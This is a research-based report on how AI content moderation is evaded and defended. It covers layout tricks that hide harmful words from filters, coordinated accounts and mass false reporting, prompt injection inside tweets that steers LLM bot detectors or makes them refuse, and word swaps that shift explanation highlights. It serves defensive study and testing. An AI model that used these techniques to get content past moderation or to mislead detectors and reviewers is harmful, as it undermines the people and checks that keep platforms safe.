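People also read spacing, position and emphasis, which a plain-text filter may ignore. For *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss*, presented at USENIX Security 2026, researchers placed short harmful messages inside harmless reviews of things such as hotels and films, arranging and emphasising the harmful words so that people would pick them out. A filter reading from left to right finds the same words scattered through the review.

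The researchers asked 120 people to compare 108 layouts, then showed the best 21 to another 250 people, who had to type out any harmful words they found. Participants recognised the message in about 80 percent of cases on average, and in 92 percent with the best layout. The team then tried that layout once on each post. Detection fell from between 45 and 100 percent on the original messages, depending on the system and type of harm, to between 0 and 17 percent.

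The main result is under 1 percent detection with over 86 percent human recognition. In that test, the attacker can try three different layouts and succeeds if any one of them passes. Detection was higher for four older open-source classifiers, tested separately from the main thirteen systems, which still caught 12 to 16 percent of the posts after three attempts.

Much of the effect comes from the surrounding text. Mixing the harmful words into a review without any emphasis got about 70 percent of the posts past Perspective, and adding emphasis raised this to 99 percent. The researchers ran laboratory tests on moderation services and models and posted nothing on a live platform. A real attacker can use only the formatting that the platform allows, and a layout may display incorrectly on a screen of a different width. Several of the tested systems, including GPT-4o, are older than the models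 a platform would choose today.

### When people can read what the filter misses

Participants in the layout study knew they were looking for harmful language, so the 92 percent probably overstates how much someone scrolling through reviews would notice. The figure is a better guide to reviewers, who are also looking for harm, although they may have less time. In a separate check with harmless texts alone, participants reported harm in only about 3 percent of cases.

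Suppose 100 posts use the best layout and the filter passes 97 of them. Those 97 stay up, at least until somebody reports them. If reviewers saw all 100 and did as well as the participants, they would miss about 8. So the attack would usually fail unless no reviewer sees the post, or a "safe" verdict beside it leads the reviewer to ignore what they can read. The participants saw no AI verdict, so we can't tell from the study how often a verdict would have that effect.

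A user report can bring a post that evades the filter to a reviewer, unless a language model removes it from the review queue first, as can happen at Meta. If that model receives the same plain text as the filter, it may make the same mistake and remove the post before a reviewer sees it. This is an inference from the design, but an operator can easily test it by reporting posts known to pass the filter.

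Coded language is different, because a reviewer who doesn't know the code could clear the post without any help from the AI.

### Defences and their costs

Text normalisation converts disguised characters back into ordinary ones before the filter reads the post. *Baszta* (2026) describes a Polish safety classifier that uses it. Without normalisation, six kinds of alteration lowered the classifier's average score across categories from 0.496 to 0.405 and changed 8.7 percent of its predictions. With normalisation, the score recovered by about 0.07 and only 3.0 percent of predictions changed. Look-alike letters from other alphabets no longer had any effect. However, the developers tested only alterations they had applied themselves, so those invented by real users would probably get through more often.

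Normalisation is likely to cause false alarms. Hosseini and colleagues warned in 2017 that spell-checking could increase them. A correction might, for example, turn an unusual surname into an insult. The Polish system avoids some of these errors by leaving web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone. Normalisation also can't decode slang, and it does little against layout attacks. Even if the platform removes all colour and formatting, the harmful words remain scattered through the review, and capital letters can still make them stand out. About 80 percent of participants recognised a layout that relied only on capitals.

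The platform could also render each post as a phone would display it and give the picture to a model that can read images, alongside the ordinary text check. This addresses the cause of the layout problem, but none of these studies measured whether it works. It would require an extra model call for every post, unless the operator used it only for posts with unusual spacing or formatting. The model might also read the picture line by line and miss the same pattern, or find accidental words in harmless posts. The layout study instead recommends training filters to recognize these layouts, but does not report how much that helps.

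Retraining on new patterns is better supported by evidence. When a new kind of alteration appears, ContiGuard trains on it along with a few stored examples of the earlier kinds, so that it can still detect those. A language model also generates guesses about what the altered text may mean, and the classifier uses these along with the text. After training on all nine kinds in turn, ContiGuard averaged 86 percent accuracy. Its accuracy was even higher on a separate collection of altered posts written by real users, where the previous best detector had reached 67 percent.

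The existing detectors that averaged 55 to 65 percent had no such training, so they aren't a fair comparison. A similar classifier that learned the nine kinds one after another, without ContiGuard's additions, reached 78 percent. One that trained on all nine together reached 86 percent, the same as ContiGuard. ContiGuard's benefit is therefore mainly that an operator can keep up with new tricks without retraining on everything each time. With a fifth of the training data, each update took about nine minutes. A version that leaves out the language model when checking posts handles about 220 a second. Some retraining is necessary, because classifiers that had learned only one kind of alteration often did no better than chance on the others.

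Kang and colleagues report only accuracy, which combines missed harm with false alarms, and they didn't let an attacker adapt to the finished system. Jian and colleagues did test against an adapting attacker, after retraining three small models on 5,000 labelled posts from a real moderation system. After twelve rounds of rewriting, the attack succeeded against one model 89 percent of the time, compared with 92 percent before retraining, and the other two models were no safer than before. The training posts were a general sample of moderation cases, so more recent examples of evasion might have helped more.

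Retraining can also make the filter less accurate on ordinary posts. Furniturewala and Zubiaga (2025), in *Towards Inclusive Toxic Content Moderation*, attacked two kinds of classifier with full access to their internals, far more access than a poster has. Adding altered examples to the training data raised accuracy on attacked posts from near zero to between 45 and 66 percent. For classifiers trained on machine-written statements about minority groups, accuracy on ordinary posts did not fall. For those trained on human-written comments, it fell by 6 points in one case and 11 in the other, to 84 percent. A filter that flagged nothing would have scored 92 percent, because only 8 percent of those ordinary comments were toxic.

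Another defence from the same study, which needs less computation, shows how overall accuracy can mislead. Furniturewala and Zubiaga switched off two of a classifier's 144 attention heads, small components that pass information between words. Accuracy on attacked comments rose to 73 percent, and accuracy on ordinary comments fell by only 0.6 points. But that drop grew with the share of toxic comments in the test, from 1.7 points when 10 percent were toxic to 36.9 points when 90 percent were. These last two figures imply that the classifier now missed about 40 more of every 100 ordinary toxic comments.

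The improvement on attacked comments also mostly concerns smearing. The researchers attacked 7,400 comments, of which 583 were toxic, and succeeded with 2,415. At least three quarters of the successes were therefore harmless comments that the classifier mislabeled as toxic. Making a classifier less likely to flag any comment corrects such mistakes, but it also makes whitewashing easier.

The same defence helped some groups more than others. In one classifier, it raised accuracy on attacked comments that mentioned Black people by 50 points, compared with 58 for comments that mentioned White people. Among the machine-written statements, the gain ranged from 10 points for statements about Chinese people to 43 for Native Americans. Some groups had fewer than 30 examples, so the most extreme differences may be due to chance. Even so, a platform that checks only the average could leave one group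 much less protected without knowing it.

To limit how often someone can test the filter, Hosseini and colleagues proposed temporarily blocking users whose posts repeatedly fail it. Such query limits work against slow trial and error, as the word-replacement method's failure on long articles shows. They do much less against an attack that needs one to three attempts, and nothing against rewrites already perfected on another model. An attacker can also spread attempts across many accounts, so per-account limits need support from methods that detect coordination. They may also block people who swear a lot or whose harmless posts often trigger the filter, and these studies don't measure how many people this would affect.

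Withholding scores and reasons from posters should help too, since both TREPAT and the twelve-round rewriting relied on them. The gain is unmeasured. A platform also can't withhold everything, because users need to know why a post was removed in order to appeal.

### A test procedure

The following procedure tests the filter alone, before any reviewer or explanation is involved.

1. Fix the version of the filter, its instructions and its thresholds. Write down the threat model, including how many attempts the attacker gets.
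2. Collect harmful posts and harmless ones in every language the platform serves. Include harmless posts that name demographic groups, quote abuse or contain unusual spellings. Have people label all of them before testing begins.
3. Run the unaltered posts first. Without this baseline, a post that the filter would have missed anyway looks like a successful attack.
4. Alter the harmful posts by spelling, rewording, coded language and layout, and keep the results for each separate. Use posts that real users have written to evade the filter as well as artificial ones.
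5. Ask people who haven't seen the originals what each altered post means. Mix in harmless posts to catch participants who report harm everywhere, and for coded language include people who know the code.
6. Record whether the filter removes, escalates or passes each altered post. Do this for one attempt, for three and for the most that the platform's limits allow, showing the attacker only what a real poster would see. Then repeat the test with posts developed against a different model.
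7. Switch on each defence separately and run everything again, including the harmless posts. Keep at least one kind of alteration hidden from the people who build the defences, to find out whether they work on something new.
8. Report missed harm and false alarms separately for each language and demographic group, with the number of posts behind every figure.

The number of test posts limits what a good result can prove. If the filter catches all n altered posts, the true share that gets through could still be as high as about 3/n, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. If it catches all of 100 posts, the true rate could therefore still be about 3 percent, and showing that the rate is below 1 percent requires catching all of about 300. The posts also have to vary in how they try to evade the filter, since 300 respellings of one insult test little more than a single trick.

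False alarms need the same care because harmless posts are much more common than harmful ones. In the Bluesky sample described earlier, about 27 of every 1,000 posts were unsafe. If 9 of those 27 use some form of evasion, and a new defence raises detection of them from 20 to 80 percent, the filter catches about 5 more harmful posts. If the defence also flags one more harmless post in every hundred, it adds about 10 false alarms. This may be acceptable if a flag only sends the post to a reviewer, but much less so if it removes the post automatically.

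## Finding coordinated accounts that work against moderation

A filter that did well in every test so far could still miss a coordinated campaign, because its posts may not break any rules. Suppose fifty accounts each post that a local councillor should resign. Each post is ordinary political speech, and a moderator who sees only one should leave it up. But if one person secretly runs all fifty accounts, the posts deceive readers about how many people want the resignation. A system can find such coordinated inauthentic behaviour only by comparing accounts.

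Similarly, a moderation system can spot coordinated false reports only if it considers them together. One report that calls a harmless post a death threat looks like an honest mistake, but three hundred such reports against one person within an hour look organised.

### How detectors link accounts

Detectors look for pairs of accounts that behave more alike than chance would explain, then join the pairs into groups for an investigator to examine. The usual signals are copied text, shared links and activity at nearly the same time.

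Three hypothetical accounts, A, B and C, all criticise the councillor. In one month, each posts 20 times and shares 10 different links.

| Pair | Links both shared | Links either shared | Overlap | Posts within five minutes of each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 8 | 12 | 0.67 | 12 |
| A and C | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 1 |
| B and C | 1 | 19 | 0.05 | 0 |

To judge the last column, we need to know how many matches to expect by chance. If people post at random during 16 waking hours a day, a 30-day month has 28,800 minutes when they might post. The five minutes before and after each of A's posts cover 200 of those minutes, or 0.7 percent. We would expect about 0.14 matches from B's 20 posts, but there are 12. A and B are almost certainly connected, while C probably just shares their opinion.

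But the connection may be innocent. A and B could belong to the same residents' group and post whenever its newsletter arrives. The table is evidence of coordination, but showing that somebody is hiding something takes further evidence, such as one device logging in to both accounts.

The chance calculation is also too simple, because people post in response to the same news. *TeleTwin* (Antonakaki and Ioannidis, 2026) covers 1.07 million messages from 195 public Telegram channels. On the first day of the June 2025 war between Iran and Israel, the channels posted about ten times as many messages on the conflict as on a median day that summer. Even in quieter months, one in ten forwarded messages followed the original within about two and a half minutes. A fairer baseline for A and B is how often other accounts that discuss the councillor match by accident.

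On large platforms, some innocent accounts will look coordinated by chance. A million accounts form about 500 billion pairs, so a coincidence with odds of one in a million would still link about 500,000 innocent pairs. Investigators therefore want several kinds of evidence before they act.

Whoever runs A and B can also adapt by having a language model reword each message, leaving hours between posts and dropping the links. Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested this by inserting campaigns written by a language model into their real Telegram data, so they knew which messages belonged to a campaign. Detectors that relied on identical text, shared links or timing failed against these changes. Comparing the meaning of messages, even across languages, detected the loud campaigns but not the quiet ones. It also raised false alarms about some political perspectives more often than others.

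They then repeated the test inside a simulated Telegram in which language models played the channels, and every detector failed. The simulated background messages were about 40 times more alike in meaning than real ones, so a campaign no longer stood out. An operator who tests a detector only on simulated traffic could easily misjudge it.

Another approach is to estimate whether each message is AI-written, then look for concentrations of such messages by user, period and topic. *Tracing artificial campaigns in social media streams* (Grimme, 2026) tested this method on planted campaigns and recovered clear patterns. In posts from the 2024 US presidential election, it found growing amounts of AI-written content and coordinated activity. Nobody has a list of the true campaigns in the election data, so we can't tell how many of those findings are correct. Many ordinary people also write with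 AI, and some operators try to hide that they use it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes users who asked ChatGPT to leave out em-dashes, which readers often take as a sign of AI text.

The company that supplies the AI can sometimes see a connection that the platform can't. In the same report, OpenAI found that someone linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network, had generated seven tweets with one prompt. Six of them appeared on X, each worded differently and posted from a different account. X would have seen the posts but not the prompt that connected them. This only works if the operators use a company's hosted model, because people who run an open-weight model on their own computers leave no such record.

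### False fronts and a bot farm

On 8 October 2026 the company published OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, about two campaigns that hid behind seemingly independent people and organisations.

The first, which OpenAI calls "Dark Clark", came from Russia and mainly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation in Latin America. According to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026), the operators ran a fake research centre and hired local people who apparently did not know whom they worked for. These employees wrote much of the published material. The operators used ChatGPT to write fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings, and some of the false claims spread far enough to prompt fact-checks and official denials. However, they mostly used ChatGPT to write internal reports to an unknown superior, according to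 Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

The second, "Bogus Bylines", came from Iran. Its operators posed as seven invented journalists to pitch articles about the US-Iran conflict, and OpenAI found nearly 100 of these articles published or republished in about a dozen outlets. One outlet had almost 2 million Facebook followers. The operators also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted few likes, views or replies.

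A detector like the one in the worked example would probably have found the comments but missed the more important parts. Real employees writing original research in good faith don't post copied text at matching times, and a freelance journalist with a false name looks much like one with a real name.

Antoniuk reports that OpenAI saw signs of a link between the Russian campaign and an organisation known as Politology or La Compania, but did not attribute the campaign to a specific group. OpenAI did not name anyone behind the Iranian campaign.

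OpenAI rates an operation's reach on the Breakout Scale, which runs from 1 to 6. Category 1 activity stays on one platform, while Category 4 material has been picked up by mainstream media. Bot Mutiny reports that Dark Clark was the first operation OpenAI had disrupted at Category 5. Operators have a reason to exaggerate their success to superiors, so the outside fact-checks and denials are better evidence of reach than the internal reports.

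X's announcement in late August 2026 covered far more accounts but gave much weaker evidence of influence. X said it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts (Nitzberg, 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). Only 200 of them had posted about American AI and energy policy, including complaints about electricity prices and data centres. X claimed only that these 200 accounts posted in a way that "could manipulate a legitimate debate" (quoted in TechSpot, 2026, *X says China used hundreds of bot accounts to amplify fears*).

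Renée DiResta, who used to analyse such takedowns at the Stanford Internet Observatory, writes in *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research is Good Again* (2026) that platforms can see internet addresses, login patterns and devices, which may give them confidence that a network operates from China. But these signals don't always establish who runs the network, whether the government directs it or whether it achieved anything. X used to give outside researchers its data on removed networks so that they could check these things.

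The available evidence suggests that these accounts had a tiny audience. Stan (2026), in *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience*, reports that a researcher at Clemson University found no engagement for most of the accounts X had blamed. In June, OpenAI had described posts of Chinese origin against American data centres and found no meaningful spread beyond the operation. OpenAI put a related campaign, which falsely claimed that ChatGPT user data had leaked, in its lowest category.

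Low engagement is common in such networks. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) reports that six networks targeting the 2022 US midterm elections posted 705,864 tweets. Of these, 84 percent received no likes, although the most successful had over 31,000 engagements. The account that posts a message may matter more than the text. One of the six Rybar-linked tweets, from an account with more than 600,000 followers, had over 150,000 views, while another, from an account with 827 followers, had 57. According to DiResta, AI can increase the quantity and quality of campaigns, but whether they change public opinion remains unsettled.

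An attack on moderation needs no audience. If a group wants an account suspended, it only has to convince the filter or one reviewer.

### False reports, forged evidence and full queues

The most detailed public account of such attacks comes from the attackers' own status reports. In February 2026 OpenAI described a user, linked to Chinese law enforcement, who had asked ChatGPT to polish these reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports mentioned over 100 tactics against dissidents and other critics. According to one, 300 people in a single province worked on these operations.

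One target was Hui Bo, a dissident with about 11,000 followers on X. According to the status reports, operators posted abusive replies to him, provoked him into arguing back, and then reported his answers thousands of times, with the stated aim of triggering X's automated systems. The operators also claimed to have created dozens of accounts that copied his, so that people searching for him would find the copies.

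OpenAI could confirm that by late November 2025 X had restricted Hui's account, and that a search for his name showed many imitations. It could not confirm that anyone had sent the reports, or that they caused the restriction, because only X holds that information. The three targeted accounts that OpenAI checked, including Hui's, were still active at the end of November. In one update, the user recorded that the unit had made over 50,000 posts across more than 200 Western platforms, and that fewer than 150 of those posts had received over 300 shares or comments. That low figure makes the updates a little more believable, since someone inventing results would probably have claimed more engagement.

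The attack on Hui is harder to stop than ordinary smearing because a provoked person may reply with an insult that really does break a rule. The filter could then label the reply correctly, explain the label faithfully, and still do what the attackers wanted. To understand what had happened, a reviewer would have to see the whole exchange and the number of accounts reporting it.

Other tactics used fabricated evidence. The user suggested that AI-generated "screenshots" accompanied some of the false reports against another account. A platform can largely defeat this by ignoring screenshots of its own posts and looking up the stored originals, though that doesn't help with private messages it can't read or posts on other services. A Chinese official also described an attempt to get something taken down by presenting forged US county court documents to a social media platform. The official said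 the attempt was never completed but showed potential.

Meta has direct evidence of mass reporting because it receives the reports. In early 2022 it announced that it had removed about 200 accounts operated from Russia that had worked together to report people, mostly in Ukraine and Russia, for invented violations. The accounts had filed hundreds and sometimes thousands of complaints against a target. This shows that attackers do use mass reporting. The Chinese case adds a plausible but partly unconfirmed account of how they plan it and what AI contributes.

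Attackers can also send so many cases that reviewers fall behind, even if the reviewers recognize every false one. Suppose a team can decide 2,000 cases a day and normally receives 1,500. An extra 1,000 false reports or appeals a day would leave 500 more cases undecided each day, and after four days a new case would wait a full day for a reviewer. If the threat to kill the councillor on Saturday arrived on Friday, reviewers wouldn't see it until Saturday, which is late enough for the attacker to succeed.

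Fact-checkers faced a similar attack in Operation Overload, which the Finnish company CheckFirst and the non-profit Reset Tech exposed in 2024. A pro-Russian network sent fabricated stories to newsrooms and fact-checkers with requests to verify them. The investigators concluded that the network wanted to use up the recipients' time and get the stories repeated in debunking articles. The same method could work better against a moderation queue, because a platform may have a legal duty to handle every report, whereas fact-checkers choose what to investigate.

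These floods are becoming easier to run. The operators described in OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) asked ChatGPT for code to automate logins and manage interactions on several platforms.

No public description of these operations shows attackers deliberately shaping the explanation a model gives a reviewer. The closest cases are the fabricated screenshots and court papers, which were meant to mislead whoever judges a report. The lack of known cases is only weak evidence that nobody has tried, because outsiders can see that an account was suspended but not the explanation shown to the reviewer. Even the false reports became known mainly because an operator wrote about them in ChatGPT.

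### Attacks on language-model bot detectors

Experiments show that text in an account's own posts can mislead a model that judges the account. In *Breaking and Defending LLM-Powered Social Media Bot Detection Systems*, Orenstein and Birman (2026) gave language models the profiles and tweets of 1,000 bots (accounts run by software) and 1,000 genuine Twitter users, and asked whether each account was a bot. Before any attack, Meta's Llama 3 8B was right 91 percent of the time and Google's Gemma 7B 89 percent. Mistral 7B called nearly every account human and was right 52 percent of the time, about the same as guessing.

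The attacker could change only the tweets. In one kind of attack, a language model rewrote a bot's tweets to sound more genuine. Averaged across the rewriting models, this lowered Gemma's accuracy to between 57 and 64 percent, depending on the method, and Llama's only to between 81 and 89 percent. The other kind was prompt injection, in which the tweets contained text that pushed the model towards a verdict, made it refuse the task or kept it from finishing an answer.

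The paper's headline figure, a reduction in accuracy of up to 48 percent, comes from prompt injection against Gemma. Average accuracy fell from 89 to 47 percent, a relative drop of 48 percent. Probably far more than half of the attacked bots escaped detection. Gemma had correctly cleared 92 percent of the human accounts, which made up half the sample. If it continued to do so but missed every bot, its accuracy would be 46 percent. The measured 47 percent is therefore consistent with nearly all the attacked bots getting through.

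Some defences made the models less accurate. When Orenstein and Birman simply warned the models that the tweets might contain manipulation, average accuracy under prompt injection fell from 47 to 25 percent for Gemma and from 49 to 39 percent for Llama. A warning that listed typical signs of manipulation raised it to 55 percent for Gemma and 80 percent for Llama. An operator therefore has to test even a reasonable-sounding instruction on the model in use.

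The main defence, LSABRE, uses several models, some of which first vote on whether the account's text looks manipulated. If the vote is yes, the system adds defensive instructions before the detector classifies the account. The results below are averages over the attacks and exclude Mistral.

| | Accuracy | Bots found | Humans wrongly called bots |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 90% | 93% | 13% |
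| Attack, no defence | 73% | 56% | 11% |
| Attack, with LSABRE | 86% | 86% | 13% |

LSABRE recovered most of the lost accuracy. Orenstein and Birman describe the 86 percent as performance under strong adaptive attack, but this overstates what they tested. The attacker had one attempt and no chance to adjust it after seeing the finished defence. The defence tests used only the simplest kind of rewriting attack. Orenstein and Birman also chose LSABRE's components based on how well each did against these attacks, so a new attack would probably get through more often.

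The false alarms would be a bigger problem on a real platform, where fewer than half of accounts are bots. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 accounts are bots. At the rates in the table, LSABRE would find 43 of them and wrongly flag about 124 people, so about three quarters of the flagged accounts would belong to people. That error rate might be tolerable for choosing which accounts to investigate, but not for suspending them automatically.

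Accuracy also changed without any attack, so a test result can go out of date in months. When the researchers repeated the basic test about six months later, Gemma's accuracy had dropped from 89 to 79 percent and Llama's from 91 to 85. They suggest that model updates may be responsible.

Each detector also gave a written explanation with its verdict, but the study scored only the verdicts. We can infer that an attacker who controls the verdict through the tweets also has some influence over the explanation, but we can't infer that the explanation would convince anyone. The detectors also judge accounts one at a time. They would miss fifty accounts run by hand by a team, and could flag a harmless account that posts weather forecasts automatically.

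### Reports written with AI help

AI can also influence what honest users report. The European Union's Digital Services Act requires platforms to let people report illegal content, with a sufficiently substantiated explanation of why it is illegal. Few users know the law, so a platform might offer an AI assistant that suggests which provision applies.

*AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (Sekwenz, Biswas and colleagues, 2026) tested two kinds of AI assistant with 450 people in Germany. A third had no AI help, a third saw one suggested provision with a short reason, and the rest saw arguments for and against several provisions. Everyone with an assistant reported two illegal posts, one where its advice was right and one where it was wrong.

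When the advice was wrong, 46 percent of people who saw a single suggestion chose the correct provision, compared with 74 percent of those who saw arguments on both sides. When the advice was right, the figures were 87 and 82 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. People who saw both sides took longer, with a median of 236 seconds compared with 204. People made the most mistakes when the suggested provision was wrong but legally close to the right one.

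The balanced arguments did not improve people's written reasons. They also did not reduce excessive removal requests when the suggested provision was too broad. In that case, 92 percent of participants who saw the balanced arguments asked for removal or a similarly severe action, compared with 82 percent of those who saw a single suggestion, though this difference could be due to chance.

Sekwenz and colleagues planted the errors themselves, so the study doesn't show that an attacker could cause them. But if the assistant reads the reported post, the post's author could try to misroute the report by steering the assistant's suggestion. Going by the 46 percent figure, just under half of people might still report such a post correctly.

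An assistant would also make coordination harder to detect. If a thousand strangers use it to report the same post, their reports may cite the same provision in nearly the same words. A detector that looks for copied text could wrongly flag them as an organised group.

### Discounting coordinated reports without silencing people

A platform can give less weight to people whose past reports were wrong. One simple formula is:

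**weight = (reports upheld + 1) ÷ (reports filed + 2)**

A new user starts with a weight of 0.5. Someone with 9 of 10 reports upheld has a weight of 0.83, and someone with none of 20 upheld has 0.05. This weighting quickly reduces the influence of accounts that file only false reports. Patient attackers can avoid this by first filing correct reports about obvious spam.

The formula also assumes that the earlier decisions were right. If the filter handles a language badly, it will wrongly reject honest reports from the people who speak it. Their weights then fall, so their later reports count for less, even though those reports may be about real threats. To limit this, the operator can leave out decisions that were later overturned, let old results expire and compare average weights between languages.

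Report history does not help against a thousand new accounts, so the platform also needs to discount reports that aren't independent. Survey researchers have a formula for a similar problem, in which people from the same household or street tend to give similar answers. Applied to reports, it is:

**effective number of reports = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × r)**

Here n is the number of reports and r measures how closely the reporters' behaviour matches, from 0 for strangers to 1 for accounts that always act together. If 300 accounts report a post, their reports count as 300 when r is 0, 75 when r is 0.01, and 2 when r is 0.5.

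Genuine complaints can be coordinated too. Suppose a far-right account posts threats against a mosque, and 300 members of the congregation report it after someone shares the link in a group chat. They report it within minutes of each other, give the same reason and may never have reported anything before. The formula treats this like a raid and counts the 300 reports as about 2.

How much this matters depends on how the platform uses the number of reports. If a post comes down automatically after 100 reports, the discount protects people like Hui Bo but leaves the threat to the mosque online. It is safer to use the count only to decide how soon someone reviews a post, and to base the decision on what the post says. The platform should also make sure that discounting never puts a post lower in the queue than one credible report would. The congregation then gets a prompt review, and a raid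 on a harmless post achieves little more than a single report would.

Campaign-level review gives one reviewer all the reports against a target as a single case, together with the conversation around each post. This would reveal the provocation in a case like Hui's. It also makes floods of reports less effective, because a thousand reports about one post take up one place in the queue, and attackers have to find many different posts to report. But a single wrong decision affects every report in the case. If a language model summarises the reports for the reviewer, the attackers may have written most of its input, which gives them a better chance of influencing the explanation than one report would.

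Before suspending a group of accounts for behaving alike, the platform should also have evidence of deception, such as one person controlling many accounts or a false identity. People who share a group chat and post under their own names shouldn't be suspended on this basis, even if they post identical text. A false name alone shouldn't be enough either, because some real people, including dissidents, have good reasons to hide their identity. The platform can test its detection system on simulated raids and on past complaints by real communities, and count how many of the real complaints the system would have suppressed.

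## Checking whether word highlights can be manipulated

*Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) notes that people often read word highlights as causes. They expect changing a strongly coloured word to affect the decision more than changing a faint one. If the colours fall on the wrong words, the reviewer may look for the harm in the wrong part of the post.

Experiments since 2021 show that small changes in wording can move the highlights while the label stays the same. It is much less certain that an ordinary poster could use this to mislead a reviewer.

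### How software scores each word

A text classifier converts each word into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and calculates its score from those numbers. Saliency, the simplest way to produce highlights, measures how much the score changes when a word's numbers change slightly. This is quick, but it can miss an important word if the score has levelled off. For example, if "kill" has already pushed a threat score close to its maximum, changing the word's numbers slightly makes almost no difference, so saliency rates "kill" as unimportant.

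Integrated gradients avoids this by starting from a blank input, called the baseline, and moving towards the real post in small steps. It adds up the slopes along the way:

**score of word i = Σⱼ (xᵢⱼ − bᵢⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(b + α(x − b))/∂xᵢⱼ dα**

Here xᵢⱼ is the jth number in the embedding of word i, bᵢⱼ is the corresponding number in the baseline (usually zero), and f is the classifier's score for the label. α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the real post. The word scores always add up to f(x) − f(b), so if the post scores 0.70 and the baseline 0.05, the method divides 0.65 among the words.

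LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) needs only the model's output scores, whereas saliency and integrated gradients need access to the inside of the model. As *Are Your Explanations Reliable?* (Burger, Chen and Le, 2023) describes, LIME makes many copies of the post, deletes random words from each and runs them all through the classifier. It then fits a simple model that predicts a copy's score from the words it still contains, and uses that model's weights as the word scores. If copies without "kill" score much lower than the others, "kill" gets a large weight. The software used in the paper makes 5,000 copies per explanation by default.

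### Why highlights can move while the label stays put

Saliency depends on how steeply the score rises or falls, while the label depends on its height. Adding 0.01 × sin(100x) to a score changes its height by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by up to 1. Noppel compares the output of a deep network to rough terrain with steep edges and valleys, where the ground can slope in different directions at two neighbouring points of the same height.

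Integrated gradients is less exposed to this because it adds up slopes along a whole path. If the classifier's score stays the same, the total divided among the words also stays the same, but each word's share can change. LIME's highlights can also vary because it deletes words at random.

Replacing a word may also be a bigger change for the model than for a reader. *Noiser* (2025) points out that even one substitution can make a text unlike those the model was trained on, which makes the word scores harder to interpret.

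Suppose someone posts "Kill councillors raising taxes again." The filter gives it 0.70, which sends it to human review under the thresholds used earlier. The author changes "raising" to "increasing", and the score barely moves, to 0.69. In this invented case, though, the highlights change completely:

| Word | Share of the highlighting before | Share after |
|---|---|---|
| Kill | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| councillors | 0.20 | 0.10 |
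| raising / increasing | 0.10 | 0.20 |
| taxes | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| again | 0.05 | 0.10 |

Researchers often compare two sets of word scores using the Pearson correlation, r, which is 1 when the patterns match and −1 when they are opposite. Both columns average 0.20. Multiplying each word's two differences from that average and adding the products gives −0.07. Dividing by √(0.215 × 0.120), which accounts for how widely each column varies, gives r ≈ −0.44. With only five words, chance often produces values between −0.5 and 0.5, so this result shows that the old pattern is gone, but not that it has reversed.

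The reviewer would see "taxes" in a strong colour, "increasing" in a faint one and "Kill" with almost no colour. The filter would appear to have mistaken a complaint about taxes for a threat, and a reviewer in a hurry might clear the post as a false alarm. Almost anyone would still notice "Kill" in a five-word post, but the risk is greater in a 300-word post, where a reviewer may use the colours to decide which sentences to read.

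### TextExplanationFooler and its successor

*Fooling Explanations in Text Classifiers* (Ivankay, Girardi and colleagues, 2022) introduced an attack called TextExplanationFooler. It replaces words in a text with similar ones, without adding or deleting any, to change the word scores as much as possible while keeping the predicted label the same. The attack is black-box, meaning it has access to the classifier's output scores and explanations but not to the model's internals. *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing* (2021) introduced a similar attack, ExplainFooler, at about the same time.

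Ivankay and colleagues used five datasets: news stories, two sets of film reviews, Yelp reviews, and a collection of reliable and fake news articles. They trained six types of model on them, from older neural networks to BERT, RoBERTa and XLNet, which were standard language models at the time. They tested the attack against three explanation methods: saliency, integrated gradients and attention (the weights a model uses when combining information from different words). The attack changed the word scores much more than random synonyms did for every dataset, model and explanation method.

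In one news story, replacing three words lowered the correlation to −0.07, while the model's confidence in the label only fell from 0.99 to 0.97. But one replacement changed "Rumsfeld" to "Clinton", which changed the story's meaning. This can happen because the attack picks words with similar embeddings, and the names of different politicians can have similar embeddings. A swap like this would defeat the purpose of someone posting a threat, because the threat would name the wrong person. Most of the altered texts scored at least 0.7 on an automatic measure of similarity to the originals, but that evidently doesn't guarantee the same meaning.

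An attacker who can't query the target can develop the changes on another model and hope they transfer. When Ivankay and colleagues tried this with about a tenth of the words changed, some transferred attacks lowered the average correlation by about 0.4 more than random replacements did, but they were still much weaker than attacks developed on the target. The models in each comparison were trained on the same dataset. A platform's filter, trained on private data, would have less in common with an attacker's substitute, so transfer would probably be weaker still.

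Ivankay and colleagues also listed the replacements that had worked most often and applied them to new texts without querying the model, which lowered the correlation too. However, they seem to have built the lists from attacks on all their models, including the ones they then tested, so the result may overstate what an attacker who has never had access to the target could achieve. Some of the replacements were also clumsy, such as "cinematographic" for "movie".

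The successor, TransformerExplanationAttack, uses a language model to suggest replacements that fit the sentence. Ivankay, Rigotti and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating the Adversarial Robustness of Attributions in Text with Transformers*, tested it on the same datasets and types of model. They also introduced a measure that takes into account how noticeable the edit is:

**k = change in the explanation ÷ change in the text**

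A high k means a small edit changes the highlights a lot. The change in the explanation is (1 − r) ÷ 2, which is 0.72 for the tax example. If a similarity measure put the change in the text at 0.03, k would be 24. If it put the change at 0.20, k would be 3.6.

For most combinations of model and explanation method, the new attack raised k by 30 to 50 percent when the researchers measured the edit by its effect on meaning, and by 50 to 150 percent when they measured it by fluency. In one very short text, it changed "press the delete key" to "hit the delete key", where the older attack had produced "newspaper the delete key". The new edit lowered the correlation to −0.05, while the model remained 95 percent confident that the text was negative. But the new attack could still alter facts, as when it changed a sports story so that a Pittsburgh quarterback appeared to be playing against the Steelers,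 his own team.

### LIME varies even without an attack

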